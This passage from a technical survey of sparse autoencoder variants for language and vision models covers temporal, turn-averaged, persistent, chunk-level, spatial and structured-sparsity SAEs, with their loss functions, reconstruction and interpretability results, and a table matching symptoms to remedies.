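The choice of comparison token also affects what the block learns. On Pythia-160M, replacing the adjacent token with a random earlier one raised accuracy in identifying which question a token came from by 11 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on part of speech by 10 points and on subject by 2. A longer range can therefore make a dictionary more useful for identifying a particular text without making it more useful for identifying the subject.

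When passages on different subjects were joined, the most active high-level latents changed at the boundaries, but some kept firing in later, unrelated passages. Bhalla and colleagues suggest the model was retaining earlier context. The encoder processes one vector at a time and has no memory, so the activations probably still contained some trace of the earlier subject. But training the latents to stay steady could also have made them respond to traces too weak to matter. Replacing the earlier passage would show whether the latents depend on it.

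Bhalla and colleagues used SAEs to look for unknown patterns in a set of human ratings from Anthropic, comparing latent activity on preferred and rejected chatbot replies. The Temporal SAE highlighted crime and violence for rejected replies, but also formal language and quotations. These unexpected latents led the researchers to notice that rejected replies tended to be longer. A Matryoshka SAE instead highlighted topics such as bicycle parts and ecosystems, which have no obvious connection to the ratings.

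### Turn-averaged SAEs

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activation vectors over a whole turn of a conversation before encoding them. A turn is one message from the user or the assistant. For a turn $T$, the SAE's input is

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbf{x}_t$$

and the loss is the ordinary squared error on $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$.

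Averaging over each turn makes a feature's energy depend on its extent as well as its frequency and size. Suppose a feature occurs in a share $u$ of turns, where it covers a share $e$ of the tokens with size $s$. Its energy in an ordinary SAE is $u e s^2$. In the average vector its size is $es$, so its energy is $u e^2 s^2$. Two features with the same size that occur on the same share of all tokens, $ue$, therefore have equal energy in an ordinary SAE, but in the average vector the one that covers more of each turn has more.

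Suppose a topic of size 1 covers every token of a turn, a word of size 4 appears on one token in a hundred, and the two occur in equally many turns. In an ordinary SAE, the topic has about 6 times as much energy as the word. Averaging over the turn's tokens raises the ratio to 625, so the SAE would give the topic a latent long before it gave the word one.

#### Smooth or scattered activity

Der and colleagues disagree with the Temporal SAE's assumption that conceptual latents should vary smoothly. In their experience, such latents in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions. Averaging allows for this, because a feature that fires on every fifth token contributes as much to the mean as one that fires continuously over a fifth of the turn. The Temporal SAE's contrastive loss would discourage the scattered pattern.

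They don't measure how common scattered firing is. Scattered firing may occur because the concept is present on only some tokens, or because the concept is present throughout but the latent sometimes drops below the sparsity threshold. The persistence measure $R_i(\tau)$ can help distinguish these cases. A Temporal SAE may be removing an artefact if the direction stays strong between firings, but averaging seems safer if the direction fades and returns.

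#### Keeping the token-level detail

An SAE trained only on averages can't describe individual tokens. To keep both kinds of information, Der and colleagues reserve an inner block for the average and train the full dictionary on individual tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t}\lVert \mathbf{x}_t-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}}-\hat{\bar{\mathbf{x}}}_{\text{inner}}\rVert_2^2$$

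In this nested version, the inner block's copy $\hat{\bar{\mathbf{x}}}_{\text{inner}}$ comes from encoding the average vector, not from averaging the codes of the tokens. They trained all versions on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, with 32,768 latents and $k = 128$. The table shows each SAE's squared error as a share of the vectors' mean squared length, so an SAE that always output zero would score 1:

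| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested, half the latents in each block | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Two separate SAEs, $k = 64$ each | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The nested SAE reconstructs tokens almost as well as the per-token SAE. The two separate SAEs, one for the average and the other for each token's difference from it, do worse because they share the sparsity budget.

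#### Coverage against discrimination

Der and colleagues compared how well the descriptions of each SAE's most active latents characterised each of 2,000 unseen turns. They ranked per-token latents by either total or maximum activation. In the discrimination test, a language model had to pick the right turn from ten using only the descriptions. In the coverage test, the model had a structured summary of the turn with 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intent, and chose which of two lists of descriptions covered the turn more completely.

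| Latents | Correct turn out of ten | Comparisons won on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token, ranked by maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per-token, ranked by total | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Nested, ranked by total | 70.6% | 31.5% |

Turn-averaged latents described a turn most fully, but per-token latents identified it more reliably because they picked up distinctive words. Which dictionary is better depends on the task, since checking the tone of a reply calls for coverage of the whole turn, while finding a particular phrase requires token-level detail.

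In one hand-picked example, a chatbot wrongly claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles, and the nested SAE also had a latent for incorrect answers. The per-token SAE's latents covered digits and arithmetic but not the error.

The coverage result depends on the judge. In a separate check, turn-averaged latents won 83.1% of comparisons with one language model as judge. When the researchers supplied the beginning of that model's answer, the figure fell to 49.1%, no better than chance. With a second model as judge, turn-averaged latents won most comparisons whether or not the beginning was supplied. A measure based on text similarity also ranked them first, only just ahead of nested latents (0.663 against 0.658). The nested SAE's poor results in the judged comparison may therefore be due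 more to the test than to its latents.

Averaging over tokens shrinks the features of brief events. A sentence that fills 5% of a long reply contributes features at a twentieth of their original size, so the features of a single harmful instruction could fall below the sparsity threshold. The average also doesn't show where in the reply anything happened, so a monitoring system would still need token-level latents.

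### Learned timescales and larger chunks

Temporal and turn-averaged SAEs need a choice in advance about which latents should last and for how long. A Persistent SAE learns this for each latent. Luo and colleagues give latent $i$ a state $h_i$, which carries over part of its value from the previous token:

$$h_i^{(t)} = \rho_i\,h_i^{(t-1)} + (1-\rho_i)\,z_i^{(t)}$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states instead of the code $\mathbf{z}$, and is trained with the usual squared error. The coefficient $\rho_i$ lies between 0 and 0.999. Without new input, a state with $\rho_i = 0.9$ halves in about 7 tokens, and one with $\rho_i = 0.99$ in about 69. The sparsity limit applies only to $\mathbf{z}$, so a slow latent can represent a lasting topic without counting towards the limit on every token.

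This assumes that useful information continues along the same direction after a latent fires. The comparison with shuffled text, described in the section on language models, supports this assumption. The weights fitted to earlier activations were also mostly positive, and the improvement in reconstruction shrank with distance.

In SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 20$, most latents learned short timescales and a small minority learned long ones. The directions of latents with higher coefficients also persisted longer when measured separately. A classifier using the slowest latents predicted a text's subject nearly as well as one using latents chosen with subject labels, which is encouraging because the loss doesn't use subject labels.

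Reconstruction stayed competitive with standard SAEs, but the decoder had more non-zero inputs at the same $k$, because old activations linger in the states and leave more of them non-zero than code entries. When Luo and colleagues kept only 20 states per token, reconstruction remained within the range of the standard SAEs. Lingering states also make the latents harder to interpret, since a state can stay high after its subject has gone. Looking at $z_i$ alongside $h_i$ shows whether the current token supports the latent or the activation is only carried over from earlier tokens.

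*Beyond Token Scale* instead encodes the average vector of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Besides pooling, it tests a change in what the SAE has to predict. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$ are the averages of two neighbouring chunks, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A)$ is the SAE's output for the first, the main losses are:

- **Mean-Chunk:** $\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_A-\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A)\rVert_2^2$, which reconstructs the chunk itself.
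- **Cross-Chunk:** $\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_B-\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A)\rVert_2^2$, averaged over both directions, which predicts the neighbour.

A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines the two. Cross-Chunk is based on the assumption that whatever helps predict the next passage is meaningful. The network processes each chunk separately, so the SAE can't succeed by finding traces of one chunk in the other.

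On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, 34.8% of 1,000 randomly sampled Mean-Chunk latents represented a consistent high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. A latent met this standard if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. The sample included latents with too little activity to meet the standard, so differences in how many latents each SAE used could explain part of the gap.

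Cross-Chunk did best at finding another chunk of the same document when the two had few words in common. The right chunk was among its top five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal SAE. Mean-Chunk explained 93.8% of the variance in chunk averages, but neither version reconstructs single tokens. Cross-Chunk could miss local features altogether, because its training does little to encourage features specific to one passage, such as a brief change of plan.

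### Spatial-SAE

Mencattini and colleagues argue that SAEs fragment visual concepts because their loss treats image patches as independent. A latent for grass may cover only part of a lawn, with holes in the middle, while other latents cover the rest.

Their argument starts from Lubana and colleagues' point that the loss implies a prior in which the vectors' codes are independent of one another. Rearranging the patches of an image, along with their codes, therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is no lower for a latent that covers a solid region than for one scattered over the same number of patches.

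Real activations do depend on the arrangement. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than equally many random patches from the same image. Mencattini and colleagues therefore split each patch's code into a smooth part $\mathbf{s}_i$, which should resemble that of its neighbours, and a local part $\mathbf{r}_i$ for edges and small objects. They put both preferences into the prior and look for the most probable codes, assuming random noise in the activations. With $\mathbf{h}_i$ as the activation of patch $i$ and $D$ as the dictionary, this gives the loss

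$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\lVert \mathbf{h}_i-(\mathbf{s}_i+\mathbf{r}_i)D\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i\lVert \mathbf{s}_i\rVert_1 + \lambda_R\sum_i\lVert \mathbf{r}_i\rVert_1 + \frac{\mu}{2}\big(Q_S+Q_R\big)$$

where

$$Q_S=\sum_{\{i,j\}}w_{ij}\lVert \mathbf{s}_i-\mathbf{s}_j\rVert_2^2,\qquad Q_R=\kappa\sum_i\lVert \mathbf{r}_i\rVert_2^2-\sum_{\{i,j\}}w_{ij}\lVert \mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{r}_j\rVert_2^2$$

The sums with $w_{ij}$ run over pairs of neighbouring patches. $Q_S$ penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part, while $Q_R$ rewards contrast in the local part. The constant $\kappa$ is large enough to stop the local part from growing without limit. When $\mu$ is zero, the patches are independent again.

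The resulting Spatial-SAE trains an encoder to produce both parts. In artificial data with known concepts, adding the spatial terms improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. This test favoured the method because the data followed the same smooth-plus-local model as the loss. In the more informative tests on DINOv2, latents matched concepts and regions better with all four sparsity methods, but reconstruction of fine spatial detail was worse.

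Suppose a "wall" latent has size 1 on every patch around a window and zero on the window. With four neighbours of weight 1, this gap adds $2\mu$ to the loss. If $\mu$ is high, the SAE can lower its loss by activating the wall latent on the window too, even though the window isn't part of the wall. Anyone using a Spatial-SAE should therefore check its latents at boundaries and on small objects as well as in the middle of large regions.

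### Structured sparsity over image regions

Spatial-SAE encourages neighbouring patches to have similar feature activations without identifying objects. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) divide each image into regions before applying the penalty. They form each region from patches that are close together and attend strongly to one another in the network, on the assumption that these patches share a concept.

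Their structured SAE adds two penalties to the usual loss. Both have a general form for a matrix $Z$ with one column per latent:

$$\text{group sparsity}=\sum_j\Big(\sum_i Z_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \text{exclusive sparsity}=\sum_j\Big(\sum_i |Z_{ij}|\Big)^2$$

Group sparsity encourages one latent to cover a whole region. In a region of four patches, each a row of $Z$, the penalty is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ if one latent is active at size 1 on all four patches, but 4 if a different latent is active at size 1 on each. An L1 penalty would be 4 in both cases, so it doesn't favour representing an object with one latent over splitting it among several.

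Exclusive sparsity encourages latents to specialise in different regions. With one row per region, a latent active at size 1 in two regions adds $(1+1)^2 = 4$ to the penalty, while two latents each active at size 1 in one region add a total of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$.

The new penalties raised the average overlap between a latent's patches and a coherent image region from 0.516 to 0.594 on layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text. The SAE still explained over 99% of the variance and used fewer active latents. At layer 5, the share of latents with matching explanations for images and text rose by 4.3%, even though the penalties applied only to image patches.

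The improvement in overlap is moderate and depends on correct grouping. If the grouping merges a bench with the grass around it, group sparsity will encourage a single latent for both. Exclusive sparsity can also penalise a concept that belongs in several places, such as two dogs in one picture or a style that runs through the whole image. Comparing latents on images with one and several copies of an object would reveal this problem.

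### Matching symptoms to remedies

| Symptom | Remedy to try | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features have no latent | more live latents, or specialised training text | splitting of common features |
| Latents for common words fill the dictionary | a per-token bias | dead latents |
| A general latent goes silent on specific cases | Matryoshka SAE | hedging in the inner dictionaries |
| Inner Matryoshka latents contain traces of specific features | lower weights on the inner losses | a return of absorption |
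| Topic latents flicker although their directions stay strong | Temporal SAE | latents that keep firing after the subject changes |
| No latent describes a reply as a whole, or the evidence is scattered | turn-averaged SAE, or the nested version to keep token detail | brief events lost in the average |
| Features last for very different lengths of time | Persistent SAE | states that outlast their evidence |
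| Latents follow wording when the task needs the meaning of a passage | chunk-level SAE | loss of location and of details specific to one passage |
| Several latents with holes share one image region | Spatial-SAE | blurred edges and missing small objects |
| One latent covers unrelated parts of an image | structured SAE | wrong regions, or separate latents for repeated objects |
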